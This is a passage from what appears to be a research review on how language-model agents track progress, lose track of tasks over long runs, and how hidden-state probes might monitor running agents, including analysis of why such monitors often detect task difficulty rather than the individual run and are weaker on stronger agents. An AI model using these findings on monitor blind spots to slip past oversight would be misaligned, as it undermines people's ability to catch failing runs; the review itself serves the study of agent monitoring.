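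Steering did not work either. Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the hidden state in the first language layer so that the probe's estimate moved by 0.2. The estimates from probes in later layers did not change, and the arm did not act as if it were further along. The team tested only one direction, one layer and one strength, so other interventions might succeed.

The signal may still be useful for detecting a stalled robot. The detector compares the probe's estimate of the remaining time, τ, with what would be normal for the task:

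V = τ − (1 − t/E[T])

Here E[T] is the average time the task takes. If a task usually takes 100 time steps, the remaining fraction at step 60 should be 0.4. An estimate of 0.75 gives V = 0.35, and the detector raises an alarm if V is above its threshold.

On tasks left out of its training, the progress detector separated disturbed runs from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.85. The best competing method reached 0.92, but it needed examples of disturbed runs. On new kinds of disturbance, the progress detector did better, with 0.96 compared with 0.89.

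All the disturbances altered the camera images, for example with blur or noise. This could freeze the probe's estimate directly, even if the arm was still making progress. Blocking the arm while leaving the images clear would be a better test. Bhardwaj and colleagues also acknowledge that their label mixes elapsed time with task completion.

*How Much is Left?* (2026) uses a linear probe to predict how many tokens a model has yet to write and tests it across datasets. The probe has a similar limitation to the trace-position probes that Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues trained, because both measure the amount of text rather than the amount of work.

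Another candidate is value, the probability that the agent will succeed from its current state. Like progress, value can fall after a mistake, but it doesn't measure how much of the task is done. It may be 0.95 before the agent starts an easy task and 0.5 when a hard one is nine-tenths complete.

There is also a mathematical reason why value cannot serve as a percentage. If V(s_k) is the true probability of success in state s_k, then

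V(s_k) = E[V(s_{k+1}) | s_k]

because any expected gain from the next step is already part of the current probability. If 60 percent of runs succeed, the average value is 0.6 at step 1 and still 0.6 at step 50, counting finished runs as 0 or 1. Value rises towards 1 in runs that succeed and falls towards 0 in runs that fail, while average progress should rise as agents get work done.

In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal of this kind in a Llama-2-7B agent trained on simulated household and science tasks. They estimated the value after each step by completing the run several times from that point. They then used a statistical procedure to label each step as successful or failing, and linear probes separated the two with high accuracy.

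In one run, the agent had to put a roll of paper next to the toilet. It searched the shelves sensibly at first, then tried to open a drawer that did not exist. Unlike the final result, labels for each step can show where such a run went wrong. Steering the model towards the "success" direction improved its results in preliminary tests. However, a probe of this kind could do well partly by recognising easy tasks, whose steps have high value from the start.

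Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* that less than 1 percent of the entries in a hidden state were enough to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The selected entries overlapped across datasets more than expected by chance. But the researchers mainly tested them before the model had started its answer, when there was no progress to measure. The prediction therefore had to come from the question and the model's ability to answer it.

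They also trained probes to read the change in value from one paragraph of reasoning to the next, which is closer to progress. If a paragraph raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.3 to 0.8, the change is +0.5. If an error in the next paragraph lowers it to 0.2, the change is −0.6. The training data included only changes larger than 0.3 in either direction, so the probes did not learn from the small steps that make up most ordinary work.

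When Xu and colleagues set the top 1 percent of value entries in one layer to zero, a model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 75 percent to between 1 and 37 percent, depending on the layer. Removing random entries had almost no effect. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the entries they chose may overlap with ones that have unusually large values. The experiments also used single questions rather than agent runs.

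Nobody appears to have published a probe that reads percentage complete from a language model agent across unrelated tasks. An agent might not need this number if it tracks individual requirements. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) takes this approach, with separate probes for an agent's position, whether it has a key, and whether a door is open. An agent that has the key and is standing in front of a closed door has enough information to choose its next action without estimating what percentage of the task is complete.

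## Losing the task during long runs

An agent that tracks individual requirements also has to retain them for hundreds of steps. Longer runs also have more chances to fail through ordinary mistakes, so a high failure rate on long tasks is not in itself evidence that the agent forgot what it was doing.

### What losing track looks like

An agent may repeat work it has already finished. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one per message. The model had to process each new record and mark any repeat as a duplicate. When a record reappeared after 150 steps, the model failed to mark it in 20 of 80 cases.

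The model may also skip ahead. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b compute an MD5 hash, a kind of text fingerprint, by calling tools. The procedure takes 196 calls in 64 rounds, and the model has to carry four numbers from each round to the next. In seven long runs, the model jumped from round 39 to round 48, and none of those runs succeeded. Random slips would not keep skipping the same eight rounds, and round 48 begins the last of the procedure's four stages, so the model seems to have moved on to that stage too early.

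In the same experiment, Pai and Xian moved the model's earlier reasoning from its usual channel into the visible messages. The model then usually failed within 12 to 24 steps, either by looping or by finishing too early.

Finally, an agent may keep pursuing an old goal after its task has changed. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the task in a recorded household run with "put two cellphone in safe". A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B restated the new task correctly, then put the phone it was holding into a drawer, as the agent in the recorded run had done. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, lists a similar error in which agents keep using an old result after the user updates a definition.

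Repetition alone doesn't prove that an agent is lost. Some of the MD5 runs looked up the same values twice without any harm.

### Errors add up without any forgetting

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the run. Its chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and n = 100, this is 37 percent, so about 63 percent of runs fail even though the agent is as reliable at step 100 as at step 1. At the same p, the chance of completing the 196 calls of the MD5 task would be 14 percent.

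Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln s / ln p

An agent has a 50 percent chance of finishing a 69-step task if each step is 99 percent reliable, and a 693-step task if each step is 99.9 percent reliable. An agent can therefore become able to finish much longer tasks without getting better at remembering them.

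Real runs break all three assumptions. *LEAD* (2026) found that errors concentrate on a few hard steps. If 99 steps never fail and one step succeeds 37 percent of the time, the task succeeds about as often as one with 100 steps that each succeed 99 percent of the time, but every failure comes from the one hard step rather than from risk that builds up over the run. Agents also recover from some errors. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), edits by a GPT-4 coding agent eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent of the time after a failed edit.

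Errors can also spread. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) used a summing task in which later steps build on earlier results. In one 64-step run, the first error came at step 14, when the model missed a value it needed. By the end, 19 steps were wrong because of missing values, 26 because they used earlier wrong results, and none because of a separate arithmetic mistake.

A fall in accuracy during a run doesn't necessarily mean that the risk of error is rising. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average accuracy per step dropped from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and interprets this as evidence of rising risk. But its agents rarely recovered from a first error, so average accuracy could fall even if the risk of a first error stayed constant. For example, if an agent has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, about 90 percent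 of runs are still on course after step 10, but only about 40 percent after step 90.

### Whether each step becomes less reliable

Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each step on its own. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn. The model had to add that word's number to a running total, and a correct addition counted even if the total was already wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the runs got longer. The best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

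To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. Even when all of those answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the context reduces accuracy. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy fell. Task difficulty cannot explain this effect, because the researchers chose how many errors to insert. They call it self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not.

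Difficulty is a bigger concern in studies that only observe errors. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), models lost track of the state in 3.1 percent of steps after a correct step and 8.9 percent after an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of repeated runs in which a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual if the previous one was. The study controlled for the model and the task, but a difficult part of a task could still cause several errors in a row.

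Differences between tasks can also make the risk of failure appear to fall as runs continue. Suppose half of all tasks have a 0.1 percent chance of failure at each step and the other half have a 5 percent chance. The average risk is 2.55 percent at the first step. After 100 steps, it is 0.13 percent because almost all the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, even though the risk has not changed within any run. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, applies this argument to METR's data on how agents' success varies with the time people take to do the same tasks. Zhao proves that such success curves are compatible with a constant or rising risk of failure, as well as with the falling risk that some analysts had inferred from them.

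Longer tasks may also be harder from the start. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that ten models had an average success rate of 76.3 percent on short tasks, 50.5 percent on long tasks and 52.1 percent on very long tasks. For one model, GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1 percent on short tasks to 25 percent on very long ones. The study attributes this rise to compounding errors, but an agent still on its first subtask has little history in which errors could compound.

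Zhao tested the idea by having Qwen3-8B work through the same chain of calculations at two lengths. Each step multiplied the last result by one number and added another, both taken from lists in the prompt. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. In a follow-up experiment, most of the difference came from the longer lists, which added only 144 tokens to the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, also did worse on the shared steps of a longer task, and the lists explained about half of the difference. Some of the errors that make an agent seem to lose track of its task can therefore come from the size of the task.

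Serval's ledger experiment measured several skills separately within one run. The model's error rate in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19 to 1.1 percent per step after step 200. The model also had to write the number of records so far on every line, and it made no mistakes in this count over 8,000 steps. Its arithmetic accuracy stayed roughly stable.

Even the rise in duplicate errors does not show that the model got worse at the same work. When records came back after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 afterwards. The extra errors came from records that returned after much longer gaps, which could only happen late in the run, and from new records that the model wrongly marked as duplicates. It made one such false alarm in the first half of the run and 39 in the second, when it had many more records to tell apart.

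Most of these measurements come from small open models on artificial tasks, so the error rates do not apply to the strongest current agents.

### How long a plan affects the hidden state

A plan might stop influencing an agent even while it remains in the context. Mehta and Datta looked for this in Llama-3.1-70B on household tasks. After the agent's first action, they asked it for a step-by-step plan. They then replayed the same run without the request and the plan, keeping every action and observation. Just before each action, they compared the hidden states from the two versions, h_A and h_B:

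contrast = 1 − cos(h_A, h_B)

The contrast is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. Averaged over 15 layers, it fell about fourfold, from 0.453 before the first action after the plan to 0.110 before the second. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

This does not show that the model forgot the plan. Before the first action, one context ends with the plan and the other has no plan. One step later, both end with the same action and observation, which would make the hidden states more alike even if the plan still guided the agent. The replay also kept the agent's later reasoning, which may repeat parts of the plan, and the two contexts differ in length and therefore in token position. In Qwen3-32B, the contrast instead grew during the run, to about 0.13.

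Mehta and Datta's probe, described in the first section, predicts this contrast better than a formula based only on the number of steps since the plan. The probe explained 57 percent of the variation that the formula left unexplained.

The hidden state also contains the step number. Mehta and Datta probed for it as a side check and reached an R² of 0.998 in an early layer, but the prompt gets longer at every step, so token position could explain this result. No study seems to have made the step number its main subject.

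Showing agents their plan again made almost no difference, which suggests that fading plans did not cause their failures. On 30 tasks, agents solved nearly the same number whether they received the plan again at every step, only when a probe triggered it, or never. In a separate test, agents succeeded in 56.7 percent of runs with their full history, 22.0 percent when the harness kept only the basic instructions and the last four messages, and 20.7 percent when it also kept the plan. The agents evidently needed other parts of the history, such as what they had found and done since making the plan.

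### Acting without a task

Liu and colleagues tested whether agents need the task description. They took several hundred moments from real runs, replaced the description with "xxxx", and left the history, the current observation and the available actions unchanged. The prompt explicitly allowed the model to ask for clarification. The table shows the percentage of responses in which the models acted anyway, for household tasks (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). In most of the other responses, the models asked what the task was.

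| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3 | 36.7 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8 | 41.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5 | 91.8 | 99.2 |

The models acted more often when the context suggested an obvious next move. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7 percent of responses when the context suggested such a move and in 28.9 percent when the choice was open.

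An agent that is missing its task description can sometimes reasonably act anyway, because its history is evidence of what the task was. If it has just carried a book to a shelf, its task was probably to put the book there. Liu and colleagues removed explicit statements of the goal, but an agent may still be able to infer it from a series of sensible actions.

The cellphone example comes from a stricter test, in which the model gets a complete new task that makes the recorded next action wrong. As the researchers fine-tuned models on recorded runs, most became more likely to repeat that action anyway. Their attention to the words of the task description also fell. That drop would be weak evidence by itself, since later tokens can carry the same information, but the behaviour changed too. The task is still in the context and the model can restate it, so the failure is not a loss of memory.

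Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to predict the next recorded action from the situation without using the task. They added a penalty that applies when the model's prediction of the recorded response depends less on the task than it did at the start of training. On unfamiliar tasks, Qwen3-8B's average success rate was 47.6 percent with the penalty, compared with 42.5 percent with ordinary fine-tuning.

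### Keeping progress in text

Developers often have agents write their progress down, in anything from a simple to-do file to a structured record that other software checks. These notes can help a lot when they are accurate. In Serval's experiment, the model miscounted records in 15 of 20 runs when the harness put a block of irrelevant text before every message. When the harness also inserted the correct count before each message, no run had an error. Neutral text of the same length did not help. But the harness always had the correct count, and a single reminder after the first error had no visible effect in 5 of 15 runs.

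Zhao's results support restarting from a verified checkpoint. When the model received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. Restarting removed both the longer lists and the model's earlier reasoning, so it is unclear which had caused the extra errors.

Three recent systems build such records into the agent:

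- Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PABU*, train a model to describe its current stage of progress at every step and to choose which observations to keep. It then works from this record instead of the full history.
- Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *StructAgent*, keep a list of requirements, each marked as pending, verified or invalidated. Only a separate verifier can change a mark. In one run the agent appeared to have exported an image, but the verifier found no such file and left the requirement pending until the agent had recovered the image.
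- Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, maintain a belief state, which describes the current situation and lists what the agent still has to find out or do. Their system, PoS, checks each update for contradictions and steps in when the agent keeps acting without getting closer to its goal.

All three report large gains over a plain agent, but the comparison with the closest alternative is more informative about the record itself. The table lists success rates.

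| System and test | Plain agent | Closest alternative | With the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| PABU, household tasks | 48.5% | 84.5% (full history, same improved training data) | 90.0% |
| StructAgent, computer use, Qwen3.5-27B | 31.6% | 60.2% (another harness) | 62.2% |
| PoS, household tasks, Qwen3.7-Plus | 62.7% | 72.4% (another system with a task record) | 88.8% |

Most of PABU's gain on these tasks came from better training examples, in which useful actions replaced unhelpful ones. The record itself added 5.5 points and halved the text the model had to read. PABU reached 81.0 percent across eight environments, compared with 65.4 percent for the best earlier model. It took 9.5 steps on average, while a different earlier model took 13.0.

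StructAgent beat the other harness by only two points. With a stronger model, MiniMax-M3, StructAgent raised the plain agent's success rate from 75.2 to 78.9 percent.

PoS has the clearest lead, though it also shrinks with a stronger model (with GLM-5.3, the gain is from 93.3 to 97.0 percent). Much of the benefit depends on keeping the record accurate. Without the check for contradictions, the success rate in the table drops from 88.8 to 73.9 percent. On a benchmark of software faults, PoS used about five times as many tokens as the plain agent.

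A verifier can also be wrong. When Wu and colleagues examined 83 failed runs, the most common failure was misjudging the state of the task. The system sometimes accepted weak evidence or missed that a later action had undone earlier work.

### What a written record shows about internal tracking

An agent that does better with a written record may already have had the information internally and failed to use it, like the models whose hidden states contained a count that they did not report. In Pai and Xian's experiment, the same reasoning text helped the model when it was in the reasoning channel but not when it was in the visible messages. The information was in the context both times, so its absence cannot explain the failure. Records also change other things that could improve results, such as the length of the context in PABU and the amount of computation in PoS.

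Mehta and Datta's agents gained nothing from seeing the plan again. This could mean that they were already keeping track of it, but they may instead have been missing something that the plan did not contain.

A false record can show more than a helpful one about whether a model keeps its own count. In another experiment, Serval added 10 to the model's written count once, partway through the run, and the model continued from the false number in all 20 runs. When the harness inserted the true count before each later message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. A model that kept its own count and relied on it would have corrected the error without help. However, the task involved carrying the count forward from line to line, so the model may have had a second count and not used it.

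Researchers could look for that second count by probing the hidden states after the change. If the probe still read 120 while the model wrote 130, the model would have an internal count that the text overrides. The probe would also have to predict the count better than token position does, because each record adds about the same number of tokens.

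## Monitoring a running agent through its hidden states

A probe can be useful to an overseer even if the agent doesn't use the information the probe reads. If hidden states show that a run is going wrong, the harness can stop the run, call a person, or check the agent's report that the work is done. The monitor doesn't need to measure progress exactly, but its output must depend on how the run is going and not just on how hard the task is, since a probe can predict failure fairly well from difficulty alone.

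### Stopping runs early

The strongest results for early monitoring come from Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*. For each of three small open models, they collected 800 runs in TextCraft, where the agent crafts items from recipes, and 800 in WebShop, a shopping environment. After each of the first six steps, a separate linear probe uses the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action to estimate the risk that the run will fail. Each probe scores only runs of tasks that were not in its training data.

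In TextCraft, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.86 after one step. In WebShop, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.59 and reached 0.90 after the third step.

The harness aborts a run when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold saves more tokens but also stops more runs that would have succeeded. Ruan and colleagues choose the thresholds in four stages:

1. For each of the six checks, they take the successful runs of 20 percent of the tasks and find the lowest threshold that, with 95 percent confidence, lets through a given share of successful runs.
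2. They try six different shares for each check, from 85 to 100 percent, which gives 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations.
3. On another 20 percent of the tasks, they pick the combination that saves the most tokens while keeping the target share of successful runs, plus a margin of two percentage points.
4. They measure the result on the remaining tasks.

The confidence requirement makes the checks abort fewer runs when successful runs are scarce. Suppose a check must let through at least 95 percent of successful runs, and the researchers have 59 of them. A check that lets through exactly 95 percent would let through all 59 with a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5 percent. The researchers can therefore be 95 percent confident only if the check lets through all 59. With fewer than 59 runs, even letting through all of them would not give 95 percent confidence, so the check aborts nothing.

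The six checks are tuned together because a successful run has to pass all of them. If two checks each stop 2 percent of successful runs, together they stop 2 percent if they stop the same runs, but 4 percent if they stop different ones.

The table shows the percentage of generated tokens saved when the target was to keep 90 or 95 percent of successful runs.

| Environment and model | Best single check, 90% kept | Six checks, 90% kept | Six checks, 95% kept |
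|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1 | 60.2 | 45.0 |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0 | 34.7 | 17.2 |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9 | 47.3 | 26.8 |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2 | 35.9 | 20.6 |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8 | 24.7 | 13.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3 | 54.9 | 41.5 |

In every case, the average share of successful runs that the system kept was within 2.4 percentage points of the target. The probes that produced these figures also received simple facts about the agent's behaviour, such as the number of error messages so far, but adding these to the hidden states did not improve the results. Probes that received only the behavioural facts did much worse. With a 95 percent target for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, they saved 9.9 percent of tokens, while probes that received only hidden states saved 41.6 percent.

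The savings were smaller on household tasks. With a 95 percent target, Qwen-2.5-7B saved 10.7 percent. Qwen3-1.7B saved only 2.4 percent, because it had too few successful runs to justify strict thresholds.

Ruan and colleagues calculated all of this from recorded runs. The savings exclude the compute used for the training runs and for extracting hidden states. If building the monitor takes as much compute as 800 full runs and it then saves half the compute of each run, the savings equal the compute used to build it after 1,600 runs. They also did not test whether using the saved tokens for new attempts would solve more tasks.

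### Recognising the task instead of the run

A probe tested on new tasks may still be detecting task difficulty. It could learn what hard tasks have in common, such as long recipes in TextCraft, and rate every attempt at a new hard task as risky.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measure this effect by splitting AUROC into two parts. Some of the pairs of runs that AUROC compares come from the same task and the same model, and the rest do not. If w is the share of same-task pairs, then

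AUROC = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross

where A_within is the score on same-task pairs (the within-task AUROC) and A_cross is the score on all other pairs.

Their example uses two real software issues from the Django project, each attempted ten times by the same agent. The agent solved one issue nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor never looks at the runs and gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the easy issue and 0.9 for the hard one. There are ten failed and ten successful runs, so there are 100 pairs:

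| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard issue | Easy issue | 81 | correct order | 81 |
| Easy issue | Easy issue | 9 | tie | 4.5 |
| Hard issue | Hard issue | 9 | tie | 4.5 |
| Easy issue | Hard issue | 1 | wrong order | 0 |

The total is 90 points out of 100, an AUROC of 0.90. Within each task, every pair is tied, so the within-task AUROC is 0.50. In the formula, w is 0.18 and A_cross is 81/82, or about 0.99.

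The same predictor would also score well on Ruan and colleagues' measure. If the harness aborted every attempt at the hard issue early, it would keep nine of the ten successful runs, which meets the 90 percent target, and save almost half of the tokens, assuming all runs would otherwise use about the same number. But it would never solve the hard issue, and it could have made the same decision before the agent started. Token savings at a fixed share of successes are therefore real, but they don't show that a probe detects anything about the individual run.

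In the two-task example, 18 percent of the pairs come from the same task, but in a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, almost none do. In Silva and colleagues' runs of Laguna-XS.2 on 500 tasks, the share of same-task pairs, w, is about 0.0007. Raising the within-task score from chance to perfect would add only 0.0007 × 0.5, or about 0.0003, to the overall AUROC if the other pairs stayed the same. The overall AUROC therefore barely reflects within-task performance, which is what a monitor needs.

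Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this on 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models. They trained a predictor on visible features of the first few turns, such as message lengths, error messages and repetition.

| Information used | Overall AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
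| Failure rate in other attempts, nothing from this run | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Published monitors had the same problem. The researchers ran EarlyEval, a system for predicting failure from partial runs, on 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B. Before the agent acted, EarlyEval scored up to 0.72 overall and exactly 0.50 within tasks. By the end of the runs, it reached 0.77 overall but stayed below 0.58 within tasks.

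A new task has no failure rate from earlier attempts. A predictor given only the issue text and repository name scored about 0.60 on the Llama runs, so high overall scores on new tasks are not trivial to get. But hidden states contain more information about difficulty than the words do. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hidden states from before the model began its answer. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with little reasoning, the probe predicted success on maths problems with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for a classifier based on the words of the problem.

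*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) points out that the AUROC for individual outcomes can remain high even when the estimates of task difficulty are poor.

### Hidden states from early turns

A failure might be detectable in an agent's hidden states before it is visible in the agent's behaviour. To check this, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed runs from Silva and colleagues' collection through the models that had produced them. They stopped after one, three, five or ten turns of the model's output, took the last token's hidden state at four depths in the model, and trained linear probes on these states to predict whether the run would fail.

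The within-task AUROC averaged over these settings was 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The method worked, since a probe given an artificial feature that encoded the outcome scored 1.00. Probes on the hidden states could also predict the length of the run so far with an R² of up to 0.98 and identify the repository with an AUROC of up to 1.00.

For Laguna, the baseline with three length features had an overall AUROC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best probe's at all four stopping points. Within tasks, the baseline's AUROC was only 0.502 to 0.503, which is close to chance. After a fixed number of turns, text length probably depends mostly on the issue and the files involved, so it helps distinguish tasks but not attempts at the same task. A probe that decodes length very accurately could therefore have a respectable overall AUROC but be useless for deciding which attempt to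 stop.

### When the checkpoint gives away the ending

Some evaluations score a monitor after a fixed fraction of the run, such as the first 25 percent. This leaks the run's total length, because a run that reaches the 25 percent mark at turn ten must end at turn 40. Failed runs often differ in length from successful ones, for example because they continue until a limit, so the cutoff gives the monitor information about the outcome that would not be available in a live run.

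Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the leak with Automata, a published method that they rebuilt from its description. Automata reached an AUROC of 0.63 at the 25 percent mark, but only 0.57 at a fixed point where it saw a similar number of turns. The final length of the run alone scored 0.61. Much of the apparent gain at the fractional checkpoint therefore came from the length of the finished run.

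Short runs end before the later fixed checkpoints, so the rise in within-task AUROC from 0.52 to 0.65 in the Llama runs could reflect a change in which runs remained. To rule this out, the researchers followed a fixed set of 63,657 runs, all with at least ten turns. Within-task AUROC still rose in this set, from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten.

### Stronger agents fail less predictably

The signal did not appear in every agent. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50, about chance level, from the second turn to the twentieth. For Laguna and Qwen3.6, a predictor using visible behaviour reached 0.66, but only when it had the complete run.

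In a benchmark with 17 models, within-task AUROC was lower for more capable models (correlation −0.66), ranging from 0.83 for the weakest model to 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The Llama models followed the same pattern after ten turns, with an AUROC of 0.64 at 8 billion parameters and 0.57 at 405 billion. The models differ in more than capability, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues treat this as an association. One plausible reason is that weak models fail in obvious ways, such as repeating an invalid command, while strong models more often fail through a subtle mistake in work that otherwise looks normal.

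Lugoloobi and colleagues found a similar trend with probes applied before the model starts to answer. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned more, its success rate on maths rose from 86.6 to 92.0 percent, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76, so at least part of the information remained in a form that the linear probe did not capture.

### How good a monitor has to be

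Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget to find out when aborting is worthwhile, counting how many different tasks an agent would solve. Their main comparison was with a policy that ignores the current run and chooses the next task based on how likely the agent is to solve it relative to the tokens it would use. Given two million tokens, Qwen3.6 solved 162 of 500 tasks under this policy, 53 when it attempted the tasks in turn, and 173 under a policy that knew every task's true success rate.

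On 250 of the tasks, they compared choosing tasks with stopping Laguna's runs early. Stopping runs after five turns alone solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than choosing tasks alone, depending on the budget. Adding the monitor to the choice of tasks made no clear difference.

The researchers then simulated monitors whose accuracy they could set. Aborting increased the number of tasks solved once the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, or about 0.93 with five million. The early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

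To see why the requirement is so high, suppose a full run uses 100,000 tokens and a perfect monitor can detect a failing run after 20,000.

| Success rate of the task | Tokens per success, no monitor | Tokens per success, perfect monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 111,000 | 102,000 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 280,000 |

On the easy task, even a perfect monitor saves only 8 percent, because there are few failing runs to stop. A policy that chooses promising tasks first will spend a small budget mostly on easy tasks. It reaches hard tasks only with a larger budget, which fits the lower requirement at ten million tokens. On Qwen3-Coder-480B's runs, even perfect monitoring brought no gain until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

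The thresholds therefore apply to an operator who can choose among many tasks. For a user who needs one particular task done, the requirement can be much lower. For example, suppose the task has a success rate of 50 percent, the costs are the same, and the agent starts again after every failure. A monitor that lets through 90 percent of the successful attempts then lowers the cost per success if it catches more than 15 percent of the failing ones, assuming that every new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last.

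### The same problem in reasoning traces

Researchers have also reported that they can predict from hidden states whether a chain of reasoning will lead to the right answer, in one case from its first four tokens. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) reconstructed that experiment using public data containing 256 solutions to each of 128 maths problems, generated by a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

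On a sample of eight solutions per problem, the probe scored 0.849 after four tokens, close to the published 0.84. Bulut then applied the same probe to all 256 solutions for each of the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers. When he compared only solutions to the same problem, the probe scored 0.496. Its score stayed near chance at all ten positions tested, up to token 512.

The probe had evidently learned to tell the problems apart. Its overall score also dropped quickly as the model wrote more, to about 0.55 from token 32 onwards, whereas a signal about how the solution is going should get stronger with more text. Bulut's explanation is that the latest token's hidden state contains a lot of information about the prompt early in the trace, and less as the model writes.

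A much larger collection confirms that problem difficulty alone can predict correctness well. It has 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems, and most problems have only two. Bulut predicted whether each solution was correct from the correctness of the other solutions to the same problem, without using the question or the trace. The AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that studies of hidden-state probes report.

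Bulut did find that the hidden states carried a little information about individual attempts. A new probe, trained after subtracting each problem's average hidden state, scored 0.49 at token 4 and 0.56 at token 32. For three of the 22 problems, a probe trained on that problem alone scored between 0.78 and 0.92 after four tokens. In two of these three, the right solutions were four to six times as long as the wrong ones, which suggests that the model sometimes skipped the reasoning and answered immediately. The three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 wrong solutions.

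In a separate experiment, Bulut tested what happens when a model starts again by having two small models attempt maths problems from scratch with budgets from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. As the budget increased, the share of problems Ministral-3 could reliably solve rose from 0 to 79 percent, while Gemma-4's share stayed at 10 to 12 percent. Extra tokens would therefore turn many of Ministral-3's unfinished attempts into solutions, but few of Gemma-4's. A monitor that predicts only whether the current attempt will fail within its limit cannot distinguish attempts that need a larger budget from those that should be abandoned.

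### Whether an early signal remains

The results do not directly contradict each other, because the studies used different agents and tasks. Ruan and colleagues tested models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters in simple environments, with runs of at most 20 steps. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used hidden states from larger models that fix real software over dozens of steps. If weaker agents fail more predictably, one would expect to find an early signal about the run itself in the small models.

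The WebShop result also points that way. The probe for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 at the first step to 0.90 at the third. A probe that detects difficulty from the prompt should already do well at the first step, because the task description is in the context from the start. But the first search results may also reveal how hard a request is, so the rise could partly reflect the task's difficulty.

Ruan and colleagues don't report a within-task AUROC, although they could calculate one without new runs from their eight attempts at each TextCraft task and four at each WebShop task. There is good evidence that the probes can predict failure on new tasks, but it is not yet known whether they can tell which of two attempts at the same task will fail.

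The negative results have limits as well. With 142 usable tasks, the Laguna experiment could probably have detected a within-task AUROC of 0.554 or more, but not one of 0.53. It excluded runs above 16,000 tokens to save memory, and its linear probes read one token at a time. Bulut's traces all come from maths problems, and the hidden states come from a compressed version of the model. All of these results are compatible with a weak early signal, but it would be too weak for the decisions about aborting runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated.

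Lugoloobi and colleagues used their difficulty probes to send each maths problem to a suitable model from a pool. On one benchmark, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70 percent lower cost. An overseer can make this kind of decision before the run, so the probe does not need to tell one attempt from another.

### Checking a claim that the work is done

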